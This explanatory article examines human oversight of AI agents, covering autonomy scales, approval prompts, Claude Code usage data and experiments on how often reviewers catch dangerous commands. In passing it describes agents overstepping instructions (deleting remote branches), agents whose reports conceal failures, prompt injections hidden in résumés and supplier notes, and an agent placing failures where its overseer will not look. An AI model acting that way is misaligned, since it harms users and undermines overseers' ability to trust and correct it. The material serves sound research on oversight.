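# Human oversight of AI agents: how much supervision is needed and how to set it

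## What does it mean to supervise an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools that act on the world. Coding agents run commands and edit files on a programmer's computer, while other agents send messages, update customer records or make payments. Human oversight means keeping an agent's work in line with what people want by setting limits on it, approving or stopping individual actions, and checking the results. Checking takes time and attention, but skipping a check makes a harmful action more likely to go through. The people who build and use agents therefore have to decide how much to check, and where.

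A small case from software development illustrates most of the problem. Programmers work on changes in branches, parallel versions of the code that they can later merge. A branch can be local, on one programmer's machine, or remote, on a server that the whole team uses. A user asks an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the remote branches, writes a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issues a command to delete them, but the user may have meant only the local ones. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article by Anthropic about its coding agent, adapts this example from an internal log of incidents, which includes a deletion of remote branches after a misread instruction.

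Each action the agent takes here is a tool call, meaning one use of a tool, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. Listing the branches changes nothing, but deleting them removes something other people may depend on, so it matters whether anyone can restore them. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without a check, because version control allows the user to review those edits afterwards and usually undo them. Anthropic treats the deletion of remote branches as irreversible. In practice, whether a branch can be recovered depends partly on luck, since a colleague who still has a copy can upload it again, but no one can tell from the delete command whether such a colleague exists.

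Someone who reviews the command can mistakenly let it through when the team still needs the branches, or mistakenly stop it when the user did mean the server copies and nobody wants them any more. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer, human or automated, stops, and the miss rate is the share that the reviewer lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops. In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, 10 of them harmful, and a reviewer stops 8 of the harmful ones and 50 of the 990 harmless ones. The catch rate is 80%, the miss rate 20% and the false-alarm rate about 5%. Because harmful actions are so rare here, 50 of the 58 interruptions are needless even though the false-alarm rate is low. A reviewer can also reach a miss rate of zero by stopping everything, so the miss rate and the false-alarm rate need to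 be read together.

The reason behind a bad action affects what a reviewer has to know. Anthropic puts the branch deletion down to overeagerness: the agent works towards the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. It separates this from an honest mistake, where the agent gets the reach of an action wrong, for instance by taking a shared branch for its own. A reviewer who knows that the branch is shared can correct the honest mistake. An overeager action may rest on no false belief at all, and then the reviewer has to know what the user authorised. (The article lists two further causes: instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, and a model that pursues a goal of its own.)

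### Before, during and after the work

A person can supervise an agent before it starts by setting its goal, permissions and limits. In the branch case, the user could give the agent credentials that can read from the server but cannot delete anything there, a limit that holds whatever the agent does. The user could instead write "local branches only" in the agent's instructions, but that works only if the agent follows them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes this weakness to natural-language policies generally.

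In their survey of 21 production agent systems, current to April 2026, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 ask for approval of individual operations while the agent runs, and 14 accept written policies. Most systems must therefore combine at least two of these. The counts cover only whether a feature exists, and some users may have switched approvals off.

Wang and colleagues think a user cannot settle everything beforehand and then leave the agent alone, for two reasons. New sub-goals come up during the work and outside conditions change, so nobody can list in advance every permission the agent will need. Many decisions also depend on what an action means in context. For example, whether it is safe to delete all the temporary files in a project folder depends on how the user works, which a list of forbidden commands cannot capture.

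While an agent works, a person can watch and interrupt it, or respond to approval prompts, which pause the agent until someone allows or refuses a single action. The person can also answer the agent's questions. Answering "Do you mean the local branches or the ones on the server?", for example, clears up a misunderstanding before there is a command to approve. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which this kind of clarification raised task success by up to 74% compared with agents that could not ask. That figure is the best case, and it measures task completion rather than avoided harm.

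After an agent finishes its work, people can review the results or audit a sample of its actions. This suits mistakes that someone can still repair, but it comes too late to save the branches. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends checkpoints that require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions.

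### In the loop and on the loop

Nearly all writing on human oversight uses the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop". A human is in the loop if they must decide before an action takes effect, and on the loop if the agent acts by itself while they watch and can step in. People often use "in the loop" much more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to any approach in which people take part in a system's operation, including by labelling data, and traces the phrase to separate traditions in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning.

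The debate over weapons draws this distinction most sharply. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defines in-the-loop weapons as those that select targets and deliver force only on a human command. On-the-loop weapons do both under an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons do both with no human input. The report counts some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision is so limited that the human might as well be absent, a point that applies well to software. It also quotes the military analyst Peter Singer on an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, where operators have about half a second to veto the system's decision and few are willing to overrule it. The tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong is called automation bias.

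The user is in the loop if the branch-deleting agent has to wait for their approval before acting. If the agent acts without waiting, but the user can watch its commands and press a stop button, the user is on the loop. In this case that oversight is only nominal, because the server may delete the branches before anyone finishes reading the command. The same stop button could be a real safeguard for a job that takes an hour and does its damage gradually.

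### Scales of automation and the five user roles

Two or three positions on a loop measure supervision only coarsely, and engineers had proposed finer scales decades before AI agents. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied how people and computers could share control of remotely operated underwater vehicles, and set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards, if at all, and at level 10 it ignores the person. *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan's later textbook, explains that the scale responded to the popular view that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers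 no guidance, but according to the textbook it was never meant to.

A single number also doesn't show which part of a job the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the branch request, the agent can, without supervision, list the branches and work out which ones nobody has touched for a year, while the user still chooses which to delete.

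*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) introduced the scale for AI agents that others have adopted. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and it bases five levels on the user's role. The paper's running example is a request for research on the economic impact of generative AI, but the last column below applies the roles to the branches.

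| Level and user's role | What the user does | "Clean up old branches" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | The user goes through the branches and asks the agent which ones the team has already merged |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares planning and execution; can edit the agent's work or take it over | The agent drafts a list; the user strikes out the remote branches and deletes some of the others personally |
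| 3. Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback; the agent leads | The agent asks what counts as old and whether to include the server |
| 4. Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | The agent settles on a list and asks for a yes or no to the delete command |
| 5. Observer | Reads logs; has only an emergency off-switch | The agent deletes the branches, and the user can find the command in the log |

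The step from consultant to approver in the table changes how an error comes to light. A consultant is asked an open question about what they want, while an approver sees a finished choice and has to notice what is wrong with it. In this example, the error might be a single word in a command that points to the server instead of the user's machine. The approver also depends on the agent stopping to ask. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem, because developers can instruct an agent to seek approval before consequential actions, but the agent may not reliably recognise which actions those are. They also ask how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping requests, a risk that grows with approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many prompts.

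Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. IMDA makes nearly the same distinction between an agent's autonomy and its "action-space", the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow. The branch case could therefore be made safer either by having a person check the deletion or by removing the agent's power to delete from the server. The second option requires no attention from the user during the work.

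The levels have begun to appear in guidance for companies. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts all five and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. IMDA reduces them to four, and a person approves every action at its lowest level, whereas Feng and colleagues place the approver near the top of their scale. The two schemes do not really conflict, since agents at any level may ask for approval, but a reader told that "a human approves the agent's actions" still needs to know which actions and what else that human can do.

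A lower level of autonomy doesn't guarantee lower risk either. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a simple approval along the way, and conclude that the risks are similar if the user will just say yes. An agent can also work at several levels within the same task. For example, Claude Code's auto mode treats reading a file differently from running a shell command. A level therefore describes a kind of action better than it describes a whole product.

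### Two meanings of calibration

Calibrating supervision means matching the amount and kind of human checking to the measured risk of the work. Feng and colleagues use the word in roughly this sense when they ask how developers should calibrate an agent's autonomy. In the test they suggest, evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks with no user involvement. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, they add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level. The test measures how much help an agent needs to finish its tasks, not how much checking would prevent harm. These amounts can differ, as in the branch case, where the agent needs no help to delete the branches.

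A calibrated score is a probability estimate that matches observed frequencies. If a model gives many actions a 20% chance of being unwanted, and its scores are calibrated, about 20% of those actions turn out to be unwanted.

Good risk scores help decide how much to supervise an agent, but the decision also depends on what is at stake. A 20% chance that the user will dislike a formatting change hardly justifies interrupting them, but a 20% chance that they will dislike a change to the team's shared branches probably does. A score can also be calibrated without being useful. If 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, a model that gives every action a score of 1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide which actions a person should review.

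### Why agents are harder to supervise than single predictions

Much of the older thinking about oversight assumed a system that produces one prediction or risk score for a person to accept or reject. Mitchell and colleagues describe how the task has grown since then. With chatbots, people had to judge long texts or pieces of code that often had no single correct version to compare against. With agents, they also have to review a stream of plans, tool calls and intermediate results that arrives faster than they can properly check it. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and does not measure reviewers itself, but the difficulties it lists are easy to see in ordinary use.

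Agents are hard to supervise partly because they take many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a hundred steps without error only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Real agents notice and repair some of their errors, so their success rate should be higher than this. But errors also affect later steps, and a reviewer who looks at step 60 may see a sensible action that follows from a false assumption at step 12. Mitchell and colleagues point out that testing before release cannot catch all of these problems, because developers build agents to find their own sequences of actions, which nobody can list in advance.

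AI agents can act so quickly that people lose the pause they used to have for checking. A doctor who reads a risk score can think about it before treating anyone, but an agent with permission to act carries out its choice immediately unless someone has built in a stop. The person who should use that stop is usually also the person who wanted the work done. Mitchell and colleagues list this double role of user and overseer among the things that make oversight hard.

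Some side effects never appear in the final output. Agents may silently edit or delete files, or send private data elsewhere, while the document or program they hand over looks fine. Their own reports may be unreliable too, since Mitchell and colleagues cite research on agents whose reports conceal failures. Even an accurate report can be uninformative. In the branch case, "I have cleaned up the old branches" would be true whether the agent removed a few forgotten copies from the user's laptop or the only copy of a colleague's unfinished work. Someone would have to read the delete command or look at the server to find out which.

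## How much supervision do agents get today?

Much of the evidence on how closely people watch agents comes from the companies that sell them, because those companies hold the logs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), one of the largest public analyses, uses data from two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's API, which other businesses use to build Anthropic's model, Claude, into their own products. The second is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish, and parts of that analysis draw on 500,000 sessions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' data, so Claude classified each tool call, judging from the surrounding text how complex the task was, whether a person was involved and whether the action was reversible.

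On the API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", a much looser standard than the strict sense of the phrase. The figure is an upper bound on the involvement visible in the transcripts, because Claude sometimes labelled a human as involved when none was, for instance when the transcript contained a user's message that the agent was only moderating. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, "no human involved" was nearly always right. Some oversight may still go uncounted, since a customer's staff may review the agent's work later in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

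About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible, such as those that sent an email to a customer. Anthropic reports human involvement and irreversibility separately, so the headline figures don't show how many of those 8,000 calls had no human involved. Some may have been tests, which the classifier could not distinguish from real use.

A person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching unaided for unknown security flaws. If people checked harder work more closely, the share would be higher on complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence. It could not test the second explanation on the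 API because it can't measure users' experience there. Nearly half of the sampled calls were for software engineering, and a job with hundreds of calls counts for more in the sample than a job with three.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

In Claude Code, Anthropic could compare new users with experienced ones. At the time, the default settings required the user to approve each action, but users could switch to full auto-approval and let the agent run without any prompts. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions did it in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns to around 9%. (A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one in a thousand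 ran for more than 45 minutes.)

Anthropic favors reading these two trends as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when it needs redirecting, which moves them from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". A more pessimistic reading is that people get tired of the prompts, turn them off, and step in only when something has visibly gone wrong. The main evidence for Anthropic's reading is the rise in interruptions, which suggests that experienced users are still watching.

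More frequent interruptions do not necessarily mean that users are watching the agent more closely. Once a user has turned the prompts off, interrupting is the main way left to stop an action, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if the user paid less attention overall. Many interruptions also have little to do with oversight. When Claude sorted the reasons for them, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% were because users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

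Experienced users may also differ from newer users in ways that experience doesn't explain. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let an agent run, and they probably give it harder work, which would itself require more human input.

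*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) independently surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which fits Anthropic's reading. But 64% of the same developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share who often did so was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for access to the internet or connected services (36%).

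Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give agents more autonomy compensate with other kinds of oversight. These developers tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use any of the safeguards in the survey. Developers who read the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful when approving actions, either. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, against 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

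Both readings therefore seem partly right. People keep steering the work but pay less attention to individual actions. The developers' reasons for stepping in fit this pattern. 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. We would expect some gap anyway, since risky commands are rarer than misunderstandings. This kind of steering is good at preventing wasted time but much less good at preventing damage such as a deleted branch.

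The survey also has limits. The answers are self-reported, and the respondents came from social media and a paid research panel. 79% of them use Claude Code, so Anthropic's design choices affect these answers too.

How much freedom an agent gets appears to depend far more on who is using it than on what it is doing, which is a problem for anyone who wants to match supervision to risk. Developers in the survey rated the autonomy they allowed agents in 11 kinds of work, from testing to security. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between the kinds of work for about 2%. Most of the rest is unexplained, though some of it may come from individual developers varying their supervision by task in their own ways. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems were no more careful than the others, and for six of seven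 types of action they reported approving without close review more often.

### Permission settings

By the summer of 2026, many users had turned off at least some approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one "allow-rule" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer directly. An allow-rule lets matching commands run without a prompt. A narrow rule might cover a single harmless command, but many people wrote broader ones, with 5% allowing any shell command and another 43% allowing anything run through a programming language such as Python. Allowing Python is nearly as permissive as allowing every shell command, because a short Python program can delete files, send data elsewhere or issue further shell commands. It is unclear from the report whether the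 5% and 43% refer to all users or only to those with a rule, so the share of users with an effectively unlimited rule could be anywhere from about a quarter to about a half.

Other users turned the prompts off instead of writing allow-rules. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

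When prompts appeared, users approved 97% of them. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that many people click through by reflex, and in its own experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most approved a planted dangerous command. The 97% alone is weak evidence, because attentive users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which is a better clue. They are evidently willing to say no when the question is about what they want, but rejecting a plan often expresses a preference about the work and isn't evidence that they would notice a dangerous command.

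Anthropic published these statistics to justify replacing the prompts with auto mode, in which a second model checks each tool call and blocks risky ones. When a call is blocked, Claude looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, although people who had chosen a different default could keep it. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Large organisations were to get notice first. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

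The change affects people who never made a decision about supervision. In February, Claude Code users had to choose to run it without prompts, but since the autumn, ordinary users of Claude apps have had to turn prompts back on if they want them. The change also makes the older statistics hard to apply to current use, because a model now usually checks "auto-approved" actions, which previously went unchecked.

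### Supervision as a kind of work

As approvals disappear, people contribute by giving directions and judging results instead. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, and what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). In the case of the old branches, the user made the planning decision to remove them, and the mistake was in the execution.

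On average, each user prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Expert users, who have the most to contribute, also had the most to read. In sessions that the classifier rated expert, a typical prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words, compared with five actions and 600 words in novice sessions.

So far, few sessions in Anthropic's data are mainly about managing other agents. Testing code and orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines together make up 5% of sessions, so orchestration alone makes up less. This probably understates how often people manage agents, because each session gets only one label and the analysis excludes agents that run without an interactive user.

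According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Even if its researchers had spent all their time watching agents, one at a time, they could have followed only about a third of that work live. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from OpenAI's November update that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. These numbers count help with the work and leave out safety checks.

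Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) also concludes that humans remain involved in AI research and development while AI automates some components of it. The report finds no significant end-to-end acceleration. Human involvement can be slight, however. A single code change can take dozens of tool calls, and a person who steers the agent once is involved in the change without seeing most of them.

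In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding were understanding code they had not written, keeping track of changes across files, sessions and agents, and not knowing whether the output was correct and complete. Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. Many relied on measures that a model provider's logs may not capture. For example, 53% restricted what the agent could access, and 50% required an extra human review for high-risk changes. Only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions, a kind of checking that can be done later.

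## Do human reviewers catch dangerous actions?

Measuring how often people miss a dangerous action requires planting one and recording what the reviewer does; the 97% approval rate in Claude Code can't show this. Anthropic ran such a test in its tester experiment, published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

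Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused. Both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
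| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers rarely caught the dangerous commands that the check missed. They refused 6 of the 116 it allowed. If their errors had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused 13.6%, or about 16. Assuming the trials were independent, chance would produce a shortfall this large less than 1% of the time. Some dangerous commands probably look ordinary to both people and models. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, a single deceptive one could account for most of this pattern.

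The table also shows how much depends on who makes the final decision. If either reviewer could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone. If the check could only flag commands and the testers decided as they did here, 800 of the 937 flagged commands would have gone through. That estimate is too pessimistic, since people would presumably look harder at a rare prompt marked as suspicious than at one of fifty routine ones.

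Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands later in their sessions, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of the planted command was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already been through 50 prompts may have been approving prompts faster from the start.

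### Limits of the experiment

With 1,053 testers, sampling error is small (the 95% interval for the human catch rate is about 11.5% to 15.7%). The study's design gives more reason for doubt. Anthropic sells the product, and it published the result to justify letting its agents run longer without interruption. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so anyone who realised this could reasonably have approved almost anything. On the other hand, knowing that they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. It is also unclear how well they could read a shell command, since Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the text and "developers" in a chart. A programmer with a live database at stake would probably catch more than 14% of dangerous actions, but the study gives no basis for estimating how many more.

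Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 13.6% catch rate could mean that about one tester in seven reads every prompt carefully, or that every tester catches about one dangerous command in seven. An employer could improve the rate by choosing better reviewers in the first case, or by adding a second reviewer in the other.

Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the people or the check in this experiment. The 89% applies to commands chosen because they were clearly dangerous. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) examined the subtler question of whether an action goes beyond what the user asked for. It found that the automated checkers in three widely used coding agents wrongly approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions.

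The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed on his blog that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't work, but noted that the check still missed 11% of the commands. He also asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about a different risk, which is that attackers can hide instructions in material the agent reads.

### Other tests of human review

The nearest independent comparison is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 11 actions that were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 that went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who approved or refused each action individually blocked 59.6%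 of this overreach, more than four times the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment.

Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants read plain descriptions that included the amount or the recipient, while Anthropic's testers read commands. Yan's participants answered 18 prompts in a session of about eleven minutes, and more than a third of those prompts should have been refused, so they were regularly reminded that something could be wrong. Whether an action is overreach is also more subjective than whether a command is clearly dangerous. For example, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad of the help. But 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

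For a second group, a model decided which actions needed the user's approval. It sent users 10 of the 18 actions, including all 7 cases of overreach, so they should have refused most of the actions they saw. They still blocked only 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the people who were asked about every action. The prompts looked the same in both groups and carried no recommendation. Cutting the number of prompts doesn't seem to help much if the remaining ones look as routine as before, although a study with groups of 34 and 44 people could miss a modest benefit.

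A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed every action, though Yan recruited some of the group later, without random assignment. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the prompt appeared, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Setting some rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the danger.

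Programmers miss faults in finished work too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent whose output sometimes contained a defect that the supplied tests did not expose. The instructions warned that passing these tests did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded (10.8 minutes against 5.8), so time spent was a much better sign of careful review than confidence.

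People do worst when the agent itself is working against them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants do realistic jobs with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one job, a note hidden in a résumé skewed the agent's hiring advice. Only 8.6% of participants perceived an attack, and 2.7% correctly identified it. The task was harder than responding to an approval prompt, because nobody showed participants the harmful step and asked for a decision. But a user who relies on the agent's own account of its work is in much the same position.

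### Why reviewers miss things

People find it hard to stay alert for an event that almost never happens. When nearly every prompt is harmless, approving without reading nearly always gives the right result, and each uneventful approval strengthens the habit. Dissanayake and colleagues saw a similar pattern over a few tasks. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and across all tasks, the catch rates before and after a visible failure were almost identical (39% and 40%). The results suggest at most that a visible failure makes reviewers more careful for a short time.

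Automation bias can affect reviewers even when they aren't tired. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant asked for a pizza with side orders. The agent reported in its log that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant read this and believed it, though the browser window showed only two. In a later study by the same team, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

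Sometimes the permission prompt doesn't contain the information that even a careful reader would need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can't see that anything is wrong without knowing what went into the file several steps earlier.

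Human-factors researchers use the term situation awareness for knowing what state a system is in and what it is likely to do next. People lose it when they stop doing the work and only watch. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that users can intervene usefully only if they know what the agent can do, can see what it is doing, and have enough control to act before a small divergence grows. An approval prompt gives users control at one moment, but often little information about what the agent can do or is doing.

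Real incidents show both problems, inattention and missing information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts failures of user review as a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports it analyses. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

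### Does supervising agents erode the skill it needs?

Reviewers who have lost their skills may not recover with rest, unlike tired reviewers. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the routine practice that keeps operators competent, then relies on them in the rare, difficult cases that the machine can't handle. Operators become less prepared to take over as the automation improves.

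Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate their work do less of the evidence-gathering and questioning that make someone a good reviewer, and newcomers to a field may never learn to do it. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If developers train or evaluate agents partly on user approval, tired users who approve fluent summaries will lead agents to produce fluent summaries, which make the next review easier to skim. An agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could even place its failures there.

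Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent requests authorisation for actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second view is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They concede that these tools help, but reply that people need the same declining judgement to assess the explanations, and that no interface can make up for a shift that is too long. The third view is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They think this assumes progress that nobody has demonstrated, and add that training AI on the approval of inattentive people could make matters worse.

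The evidence for short-term fatigue is much stronger than the evidence for long-term decline. For lasting effects, Mitchell and colleagues rely on self-reports, studies of other kinds of automation, and an experiment with essay writing. None of these tracked the catch rate of people supervising agents over months. The study by Dissanayake and colleagues offers a little evidence on each side. People who often used agents were no worse at fixing hidden defects than people who rarely did, which counts against rapid decline. But programming skill did matter. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six members. If heavy use of agents slowly weakens programming skill, as one interviewee believed was happening to them, then Bainbridge's problem will appear later.

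The replies also leave out the possibility, raised by the tester experiment, that a separate automated check might become better than people at stopping agents' dangerous actions even while the agents remain badly aligned. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks, but only for properties that require no judgement.

### People and AI together

Adding a person to a capable AI system doesn't always improve its decisions. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combinations usually beat people working alone, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as worse "than either alone". Combining the two tended to help where people were better than the AI, and the losses appeared where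 the AI was better, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong times.

Those experiments predate current agents, but Yan's second group fits the pattern. The model flagged every case of overreach, and the people it consulted let 46% of them through. If the model had blocked all 10 actions it sent to the user, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with 3 of the 11 actions the tasks required. With people deciding, 97% of the required actions went ahead. The reviewers were much better at rescuing useful actions than at stopping unwanted ones. This is a reason not to let users override a block on a dangerous command with a quick click.

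### Reviewing plans instead of actions

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a single command. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms close to the user's own request. In the branch example from the start, the user would probably question a plan to "delete old branches from the team's server", but might miss the danger in the matching command, which differs from the harmless version by a word or two.

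Only one experiment compares the approaches directly. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites with 48 participants. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but when such actions did occur, these strategies did not improve people's ability to correct them to the same extent.

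Reviewing plans has its own weakness, since an agent may not do what its plan says. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Planning with the agent was one of the main ways the developers kept control of it. But Mitchell and colleagues report from the same study that developers trusted the agent to follow the plan, just as they treated passing tests as proof of correct code. If the system enforced the plan, for example by stopping the agent when it strayed outside the approved steps, oversight would not depend on this trust.

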